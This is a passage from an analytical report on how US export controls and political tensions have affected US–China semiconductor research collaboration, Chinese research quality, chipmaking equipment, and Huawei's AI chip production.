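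ASPI also reports that US–China collaboration is drifting back to the level of 2005. That comparison uses "collaboration intensity", which adjusts for how much each country publishes:

intensity = joint output ÷ √(China's output × US output)

If China's output quadruples while joint output and American output stay the same, intensity halves. ASPI's figures imply that China published about 15 times as many papers on these technologies in 2024 as in 2005, so even if American output had not grown, joint output would have had to rise almost fourfold to keep intensity constant. A return to the 2005 intensity therefore still means several times as much joint research as in 2005.

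*Tracking Scientific Decoupling* (Palladini and Tartari, 2026) compared US–China semiconductor collaborations with other international partnerships and found that the US–China ones fell sharply after 2019. American companies that had relied more on Chinese partners published as much as before, but less of their work was highly cited or useful for applications. Chinese institutions, meanwhile, increased both the quantity and the quality of their semiconductor research. The comparison with other partnerships helps to show that something specific to the United States and China reduced joint research. It does not show that losing American partners helped Chinese institutions, since their research was already growing quickly.

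The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also found that US–China co-authorship peaked in 2019. Research Professional News' *US-China research collaboration has dropped rapidly since 2019* lists the OECD's possible causes: pandemic travel restrictions, stricter visa rules, research security measures and hostile political rhetoric. The pandemic is unlikely to be the main cause, because co-authorship between China and the European Union kept rising.

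| Source | Research covered | Measure | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | All fields | Share of Chinese papers with a US co-author | 2017 |
| Research Professional News, on the OECD's figures | All fields | US–China co-authorship | 2019 |
| ASPI | 74 critical technologies | Volume of joint research, weighted by each country's share of the authors | 2019 |
| Lu and Xiao | All fields at seven listed universities | Number of joint papers | 2019 |
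| Palladini and Tartari | Semiconductors | US–China collaborations | 2019 |

Every peak in the table came at least three years before the October 2022 rules, so those rules cannot have started the decline, though they may have prolonged it. Huawei's listing in May 2019 is a possible early cause, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the China Initiative. Joint research also declined in many fields that have little to do with chips.

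Chinese and American authors wrote nearly 27,000 semiconductor papers together between 2002 and 2024. The next most productive pair, the United States and South Korea, produced about 10,000, according to the National Science Board. These totals cover the whole period, so they do not show when joint work began to fall. The Board's yearly figures for all foreign partners show no recent drop. The share of American semiconductor papers with foreign coauthors rose from 51% in 2023 to 53% in 2024, while China's share stayed at 17%. American chip researchers may therefore have replaced some Chinese partners with partners from other countries.

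In *Fragmentation of Global Science and the Role of BRICS*, Valitova and Sheresheva studied the whole network of co-authors on about 688,000 semiconductor papers. They found that the network has been splitting into regional clusters since 2022, with China taking over the central position that the United States and the European Union once held. But the sanctions they studied were mainly those imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the same year the broad chip controls began. Comparing the years before and after 2022 therefore cannot separate the effects of the sanctions from those of the chip controls.

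### The China Initiative and the quality of Chinese research

The Justice Department said the China Initiative was meant to stop economic espionage. Prosecutors brought 77 cases before the department ended the programme in early 2022. Only a small share of the cases included espionage charges, and many concerned academics who had not disclosed Chinese posts or income while receiving US federal grants.

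The initiative also affected researchers who never faced charges. In a 2021 survey of scientists at leading American universities, 16% of those who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason was that the initiative made them want to keep their distance from Chinese colleagues.

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, used the initiative to estimate how much Chinese researchers gained from American partners. They first scored each researcher's dependence on the United States between 2008 and 2012:

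dependence = ω₁σ₁ + ω₂σ₂ + … + ωₙσₙ

A researcher's score is the sum of ω × σ over all their papers, where ω is the paper's share of the researcher's total citations and σ is the share of its authors who were in the United States. Suppose a researcher wrote one paper with 30 citations and half its authors in the United States, and another with 10 citations and none of its authors there. The researcher's score is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0, or 0.375. The average Chinese researcher scored 0.03.

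The study then compares two groups of researchers from 2013 to 2021. The first group consists of 23,662 researchers who depended heavily on American co-authors and had no European ones. The second consists of 17,858 who depended heavily on European co-authors and had no American ones.

| Outcome for researchers with American partners | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Papers with US co-authors | About −7% |
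| Papers with US co-authors in top journals | About −14% |
| All papers | Small fall |
| All papers in top journals | About −9% |
| All citations | −6% |

"Top journals" are the most cited 5% of journals in each subject. The first two rows compare papers written with Americans to papers the other group wrote with Europeans.

The affected researchers found as many new co-authors as before, but more of the new co-authors came from outside the United States and, on average, their work was less influential. Aghion and colleagues found the greatest damage among the most productive researchers, in fields that Americans dominated, and where the American co-author had played a leading part. The loss of top-journal papers was about four times as large as it would have been if each departing American had taken only a proportional share of the work. It was closer to the loss expected if the joint papers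 could not exist without their American authors.

An earlier version of the study, *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023), also found that the affected researchers did less basic research with Americans. Their total basic research did not change, so they apparently continued it with other partners.

Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate that lost American collaborations cut China's total number of papers by 4%. The effect on top-journal papers was much larger. Chinese researchers published about 60,000 of them in 2021 and would otherwise have published about 72,000, a loss of 17% (the study's figure is about 20% because it divides the gap by the actual number). The estimate attributes the whole decline in joint work after 2018 to US restrictions, so it is too high if the pandemic or other changes caused some of the decline. A similar 2024 study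 by Li and Wang also found harm to Chinese researchers, but considerably less.

These results suggest that losing foreign co-authors has lowered the quality of Chinese research more than its quantity. A 4% loss would be hard to notice in a paper count growing by several per cent a year.

The results may not apply to chip research. China had published more semiconductor papers than the United States since 2011, so many Chinese chip researchers could probably find good partners at home. Circuit designers may have had fewer alternatives, since American teams still led ISSCC in 2022.

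### Students, citations and American partners

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examined the effects of US–China tension from 2016, when hostility towards China rose during the American presidential campaign. It used the online CVs of about 129,000 doctoral students in science and engineering. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did were 4% less likely to stay in the United States after graduating.

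When a Chinese graduate leaves an American laboratory for one in China, their future papers count toward Chinese output instead of American output. The United States would then have strengthened Chinese research without restricting or spurring anyone in China. But many of the students who avoided the United States went to other English-speaking countries, so China probably gained less than the United States lost.

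Flynn and colleagues also found that scientists in China began to cite American research less, especially recent and leading work, while American scientists cited Chinese research about as often as before. This makes citation comparisons harder to interpret, because American citation scores fall when Chinese authors cite fewer American papers, even if the quality of those papers hasn't changed. China publishes so many chip papers that a change in what its authors cite could noticeably improve its standing in that field.

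Flynn and colleagues found that Chinese scientists who had relied on American research published about as much after 2016 as before. A scientist can go on reading American papers after relations sour. Aghion and colleagues did find harm, but they studied a different kind of dependence. They looked at scientists who had worked with Americans in person, and found that the quality of these scientists' papers suffered much more than the number.

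The damage was clearer in the United States. Ethnically Chinese researchers there became 8% to 11% less productive and were 10% more likely to stop publishing, according to Flynn and colleagues. Their American colleagues also had reasons to avoid working with China. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* found that scientists with several papers co-authored with researchers in China received 17.5% less federal funding per year after 2019 than similar scientists whose foreign partners were elsewhere. Many changed topics. Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Funding losses were greater in fields where more scientists had stopped publishing, including nanotechnology and "electronics, sensors and digital hardware", and changing topics did not protect funding in those fields.

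Attitudes toward China can reduce support for joint research even when no rule restricts it. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed American scientists and policymakers research proposals that were identical except for the location of a key partner. Both groups gave less support, and attached conditions more often, when the partner was in China rather than Germany. The difference was similar across fields, so it does not seem to come from concern about chips in particular.

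Aghion and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues both study science in general, and neither group isolates the effect of the chip controls. Flynn and colleagues treat everything from 2016 onward as one change, including campaign rhetoric, tariffs, visa limits and prosecutions. Many of the effects they found began before the most concrete of these policies. Aghion and colleagues group together all the US restrictions on research collaboration introduced in 2018, and their data end a year before the October 2022 rules. Their estimate may also include some effect of the Entity List, because researchers with American partners probably lost the most when the United States added their universities to the list in 2019 and 2020.

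### How international Chinese research is now

About 82% of Chinese papers in 2025 had no foreign co-author, up from 77% in 2018, according to Wagner's May 2026 study of the Scopus database. The share for semiconductor research is close to this national average.

Wagner's totals imply that the domestic share grew because domestic papers increased faster than papers with foreign co-authors. Domestic papers rose from 464,000 in 2018 to 1.08 million in 2025, or by 133%, while papers with foreign co-authors rose from about 140,000 to 230,000, or by 64%. Wagner's figure of 54% for the growth in total output is too low because it is the increase divided by the 2025 total instead of the 2018 total.

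International papers still attract more citations than domestic ones. Their field-weighted citation impact, where 1.0 is the world average, was between 1.72 and 1.86 from 2018 to 2022. The score for domestic papers rose from 0.85 in 2018 to about 1.01 in 2024–2025. Wagner warns that the latest scores are less reliable because recent papers have had little time to collect citations.

Some of this advantage arises because authors tend to cite compatriots, and a paper with Chinese and American authors counts as a home paper in both countries. In the earlier simplified example, where authors are twice as likely to cite work from home, a joint paper would receive about 12% more citations than an equally good Chinese one. The real gap in 2018 was about 100%, so this tendency explains only a small part of it. A larger part may come from selection, because the best Chinese researchers attract foreign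 partners most easily and would write highly cited papers without them. The study by Aghion and colleagues is better evidence that the partners contribute, because it follows the same researchers before and after American partners became harder to keep.

Wagner also found that the international share of Chinese papers fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields with usable data, by between 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. The share fell less in computer science, physics and materials science, which are close to military uses, than in most health fields. Wagner argues that US security policy did not drive researchers out of the sensitive fields, and that the international share fell mainly because domestic research grew faster.

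The OECD, however, found that most of the decline in US–China co-authorship was in engineering and the natural sciences, Research Professional News reports. Both findings can be right, because Wagner counts partners from every country. If an engineer in China replaces an American partner with a Saudi one, the OECD's figure falls but Wagner's stays the same.

### The Pentagon's 1286 list

Export controls leave fundamental research alone, but a newer American rule applies to it directly. Under Section 1286 of the defence budget law for 2019, the Pentagon keeps a list of foreign institutions that it suspects of helping to divert US-funded research. Since the start of fiscal year 2026, on 1 October 2025, the Pentagon may not pay for fundamental research at an American university that involves a listed institution. The ban covers grants, contracts and other assistance, as well as research that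 uses a listed institution's equipment, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

American scientists are still allowed to use other money to work with listed institutions. But the Department of War warns that working with anyone affiliated with these institutions could harm a researcher's eligibility for federal funding, and many American scientists depend on federal grants.

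The July 2026 update lists 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, and the Department of War says it will revise the list at least once a year. Early versions consisted largely of the Seven Sons and a few military academies. The department began adding civilian universities in 2025, and in July 2026 it added Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong universities, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and security risks. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "politicizing, weaponizing and instrumentalizing scientific cooperation".

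The list now covers much of Chinese academic chip research. It includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microelectronics and Institute of Computing Technology, the University of Science and Technology of China, Xidian University, and the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, which is one of the world's ten largest publishers of chip papers. Kharon notes that Fudan also runs state-funded chip laboratories whose results go into commercial production. The list still has large gaps, since Peking University is not on it and the only listed part of Tsinghua University is a centre for security policy.

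Few joint papers can show the effect of the funding ban yet, because most of those published in 2026 come from projects that began before it. Any effect should become visible in 2027 and 2028. Researchers could then compare American co-authorship at Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong with that at Peking and Tsinghua, which are similar in many ways. The ban will also complicate later studies of the Entity List, because the Seven Sons are all on both lists and either one could cause a further fall in their joint papers.

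## Whether published research becomes working chips

A chip paper usually describes something that worked in a laboratory or on a few test chips. Before a company can sell products that use the technology, engineers have to fit it into a complete manufacturing process, get most of the chips to work, and repeat the result on thousands of wafers a month. US export controls restrict mainly these later steps rather than the research, so China can lead the world in chip papers and still be unable to make enough advanced chips.

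### From a laboratory device to a product

A demonstration device proves that an idea can work. A university team may build a few dozen transistors from a new material and report the best of them. A commercial chip is much harder to make. Even if only one transistor in a million failed, a chip with a billion transistors would contain a thousand faulty ones.

**Process integration** means making the device as part of a whole chip, without damaging what the fab has already built. Copper wiring, for example, cannot withstand much more than 400°C, and laboratories often grow molybdenum disulphide, a two-dimensional material, at higher temperatures. A fab would need a cooler method to add it above finished wiring. Engineers also have to measure the new device thoroughly so that design software can predict how circuits made from it will behave.

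**Yield**, the share of chips that work, largely decides whether the product is affordable. A simple model is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The defect rates below are invented.

| Fatal defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone processor | Yield of a 6 cm² AI processor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 55% |
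| 0.5 | 61% | 5% |

At the higher defect rate, a fab could still sell phone processors but would throw away nearly all its large AI processors, unless the designers had added spare circuits. Huawei's 2023 phone showed that SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips, but not that it could make large ones cheaply. Fabs raise their yields by tracing defects to particular machines and steps, and they seldom publish what they learn.

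Volume production requires enough machines, materials and memory chips, as well as customers. In 2018 the state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily published a series on 35 "chokepoint" technologies that China had to import from the United States, Japan and Europe. CSET's *Summary of Chokepoints* lists two of the reasons the newspaper gave for this dependence: Chinese companies preferred trusted foreign suppliers to untested domestic ones, and industry often did not use breakthroughs made at Chinese universities.

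The newsletter The Asymmetric gives the small example of ballpoint pen tips. In 2011 China's science ministry began a project to replace imported tips. A state-owned steelmaker succeeded after five years and 60 million yuan of public money, but Chinese pen makers were reluctant to buy its product because it worked badly with their Swiss machine tools and with Japanese and German ink. China reportedly still imports 80% of its ballpoints.

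Chip buyers had similar reasons to avoid Chinese suppliers until the controls cut them off from foreign ones. The controls may therefore have brought existing Chinese research into production without leading to more papers.

Published research can take more than a decade to reach commercial chips. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, described the FinFET, a transistor with a raised, fin-shaped channel, in the late 1990s. Intel first sold chips that used it in 2012, and TSMC, Samsung and SMIC later made their own. If new Chinese research takes as long, a project that began after the October 2022 rules would reach the market in the second half of the 2030s.

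### Where the controls bind

| Step | What a Chinese team needs | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration device | Laboratory tools and materials | Few, except at institutions on the Entity List |
| Process integration | A pilot production line and help from equipment suppliers | Equipment for advanced nodes; help from US engineers |
| Higher yield | Inspection tools and practice on many wafers | Inspection equipment and servicing for advanced fabs |
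| Volume production | Many lithography machines and, for AI chips, high-bandwidth memory | Extreme ultraviolet machines, the best older ones, and the memory itself |

The Congressional Research Service lists research and development, open-source technology, older manufacturing technology and staff training among the parts of the supply chain that remain open to China.

The restrictions on lithography equipment are the hardest to get around. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) estimates that in 2025 Chinese toolmakers had 12.6% of world sales of machines that polish wafers flat, 10.2% for etching and cleaning, and 9.8% for deposition, but only 0.2% for lithography. These shares include sales to older fabs, so a 10% share does not mean that Chinese tools can handle advanced nodes.

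Some recent changes in market share fit the idea that the controls created demand for Chinese equipment. Between 2024 and 2025, Chinese companies gained 2.4 percentage points in deposition tools and 2.8 in ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. They lost share in every major category of packaging and testing equipment, which the controls restrict much less. This is weak evidence that the controls caused the gains, because it covers only one year and Chinese companies had lost share in ion implanters over the previous five years, when the United States was already tightening its rules.

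China's best lithography machine could make 28-nanometre chips in 2024, while the leading foreign equipment could make 2-nanometre ones, according to an analyst quoted in *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, a report published that year by the Washington think tank ITIF. ASML spent €6 billion over 17 years on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, caution against assuming that Chinese engineers could simply copy the machine. A copy would also need suppliers able to make its parts.

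Chinese fabs have made 7-nanometre chips with older deep ultraviolet machines. These use a longer wavelength of light than newer extreme ultraviolet machines, so they must print the finest layers in several passes, and each extra pass costs money and can add defects. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that China has several hundred deep ultraviolet machines, enough to print millions of advanced chips in 2026. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* recommended much broader countrywide bans on chip-making equipment for China. If imported machines explain much of SMIC's progress, rising Chinese production is poor evidence that Chinese research has overcome the controls.

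Design software depends less on physical equipment, and Chinese companies have made some headway with it. Their share of the domestic market rose from 6.2% in 2018 to 11.5% in 2020, according to ITIF. But Empyrean, the largest of them, said in a prospectus that it could not yet cover the whole process of designing a digital circuit. In June 2023 Southeast University in Nanjing opened a national centre for design software, and its head described the task as breaking an American "chokehold". The centre is a clear case of Chinese research directed at US restrictions, but it had been in development since September 2020, two years before the broad controls.

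### How many AI chips Huawei makes

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips and depends on Chinese fabs to make them because the controls bar it from using TSMC. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) collects estimates of output for 2025. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected the company to make 300,000 to 400,000.

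The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips, but would complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 1.5 million dies would have been enough for 750,000 chips. On these figures, the memory shortage would cut Huawei's possible output by more than half. Chinese companies had not filled that gap by the second quarter of 2026, when foreign companies still dominated the market for this memory.

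Even these numbers may overstate what Chinese fabs can do. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and Huawei may have used some of them in chips it finished in 2025.

McGuire also compared the total computing power of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. The table shows the case most favourable to Huawei, which assumes 2025 production of twice the highest public estimate.

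| Year | Huawei's AI chips | Nvidia's AI chips | Huawei's number as a share of Nvidia's | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 18% | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | 30% | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | 40% | 2% |

Huawei falls behind Nvidia in computing power even though its production grows faster, because Nvidia's chips improve much more. McGuire calculated from the companies' published plans that Nvidia's best chip would go from five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times as powerful by late 2027. One reason is the process node. McGuire put SMIC's limit at 7 nanometres, a generation Nvidia last used for a new AI chip in 2020.

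Two chips that Huawei planned for 2026 had less processing power than the 910C. McGuire suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make the better design, though Huawei could also have chosen a simpler one to save money or scarce memory. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts, and McGuire used them to argue for keeping the controls.

AEI's estimate of "millions" of dies in 2026 is close to McGuire's. His middle case for that year is one million finished chips, which would need two million dies if each chip used two. They disagree mostly about how much that quantity matters. AEI warns that it will help Huawei challenge the American lead in AI, while McGuire points out that Nvidia produces far more computing power.

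### Patents, research budgets and sales

Chinese applicants filed 55% of the world's semiconductor patent applications in 2021–2022. But Chinese chip companies spent only 7.6% of their sales on research and development, compared with 18.8% for American companies. Chinese companies had 7.2% of the world's chip sales in 2023 and American companies had 50.2%, according to ITIF.

The gap in total research spending is much larger than the gap in these percentages. World chip sales were about $527 billion in 2023. If both spending rates applied that year, Chinese companies spent about $2.9 billion on research (527 × 7.2% × 7.6%) and American companies spent about $50 billion (527 × 50.2% × 18.8%), or 17 times as much.

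The Chinese sales figure is uncertain. ITIF also reports that Chinese chip designers alone sold $76.7 billion of chips in 2023, twice what a 7.2% share implies, so the two figures must come from different definitions. Even with the higher figure, American companies spent more than eight times as much.

Chinese chip design is also spread across many small companies. The country had 3,243 design firms in 2022, up from 582 in 2010, but none ranked among the world's 25 largest. Their sales averaged about $24 million, too little for most of them to design a processor at an advanced node, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

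Filings on minor ideas probably inflate the patent share. Company budgets exclude research at state institutes and universities, which produce most of China's chip papers. China therefore appears to have a lot of public chip research but comparatively little company money to turn it into products.

The growth in Chinese research has also not closed the gap with the leading manufacturers. ITIF quotes Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, who said that Chinese companies were still two generations behind, as they had been ten years earlier. China published more semiconductor papers than the United States throughout that decade. Staying only two generations behind still took considerable progress, because the leaders kept advancing.

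### Japan's decline in research and sales

Japan's shares of chip research and chip sales declined together. ITIF reports that Japanese companies' share of the world chip market fell from 52% in 1988 to 7%, though it separately gives a figure of 9% for 2023. Interface found that Japan's share of papers at the three leading chip conferences fell from almost 40% in 1995 to less than 10% in 2020.

Weaker research may have led to worse products and lower sales. But lower sales could equally have reduced research, because companies write many of the papers at these conferences and cut their laboratories when they are short of money. Philips did so in the Netherlands, which then dropped down the research rankings. A third factor may also have hurt both research and sales. ITIF blames Japanese companies' failure to adapt to the rise of specialised chip manufacturers in the 1990s, along with falling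 sales of Japanese electronics, and either could have done so.

Both figures are also shares of a world total, so Japan's would have fallen as South Korea and Taiwan expanded, even if Japanese companies had sold and published as much as before.

It is unclear which decline began first, because the market figures start in 1988 and the conference count starts in 1995. To find out, researchers would need both series from the early 1980s, with company and university papers counted separately. If lost sales caused the decline in research, company papers should have fallen earlier and further than university papers.

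In China, some of the growth in production came before the growth in leading research. ITIF reports that China's share of the value added in the world's semiconductor industry rose from 8% in 2001 to 31% in 2016. The 31% includes foreign companies' plants in China, because value added is counted where production takes place, whoever owns the factory. In 2015, Chinese institutions contributed to only about 4% of the papers at the three conferences. A country can therefore gain a large chip industry without much leading research, and China's recent success at ISSCC does not reliably predict its future sales.

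### Morgan Stanley's count of "chokepoint" companies

In September 2026, TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* reported what looked like direct evidence that the controls had strengthened Chinese industry. The figures came from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, via the South China Morning Post. Morgan Stanley examined 229 companies that went public between 2022 and 2026 on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock market for technology companies, and counted how many were working on products for which China depends on foreign suppliers.

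About one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 were working on such chokepoints, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 had close ties to the semiconductor supply chain. By a looser definition, about 60% of the companies that listed in 2026 contributed to China's self-sufficiency, up from 41% in 2022.

The count shows that more of the companies raising money on this market hoped to replace foreign technology, but not that they had succeeded. A company can sell shares to pay for a lithography part it has not yet managed to make. Chinese companies were still trying to buy millions of advanced American chips in the first half of 2026, although TechRadar says China may no longer need American hardware.

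Morgan Stanley's figures also do not separate the controls from other causes. The Chinese government has been encouraging chip and AI companies to list, and technology listings in China were on course for their best year since 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026). That encouragement would raise the share of chokepoint companies even if their number had not grown. Companies also tend to operate for years before listing, so some of the 21 probably began their work before October 2022.

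### Could China's research weaken the controls?

Zachary Arnold, the Emerging Technology Observatory's lead analyst, suggested to *Nature* that a research lead as large as China's could eventually weaken the controls. The controls withhold existing technology, so they would matter less if Chinese laboratories developed good chips that could be made without the withheld machines, or trained enough engineers to build replacements for those machines.

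In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) also expects the controls to become less effective, arguing that they can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Wessner recommends that the United States combine narrower restrictions with sustained spending on its own innovation. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says that the controls have clearly sped up China's effort to supply itself.

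China's effort to build its own chipmaking equipment began before the US export controls. China published market-share targets and deadlines for its equipment makers in September 2015, as CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out, more than two years before the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE in April 2018. China also missed its broader goal of making 70% of its own chips by 2025 by a wide margin, with ITIF expecting it to reach about 30%.

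According to McGuire, China already equals or surpasses the United States in AI research talent and new algorithms, but it cannot make enough AI chips because it lacks the manufacturing equipment. More papers would not help much with that shortage. Publishing also gives away part of any advantage, since TSMC and Intel can read Chinese papers too. The advantage that stays in China is mainly the researchers' experience, which is worth most when they can practise on modern production lines.

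McGuire's forecast ends in 2027 and Arnold's suggestion has no date, so both could be right. Production figures up to 2026 support McGuire so far. It is too early to judge Arnold's suggestion, because few technologies from the recent surge of Chinese papers have had time to reach a factory.

Huawei's stacked processors may provide an early test. If Huawei can sell them in large numbers, with good yields and without a newer process node, Chinese engineers will have worked around part of the lithography restriction. For Chinese research to overcome it entirely, Chinese toolmakers would have to build machines that can replace ASML's. They had 0.2% of the lithography market in 2025.
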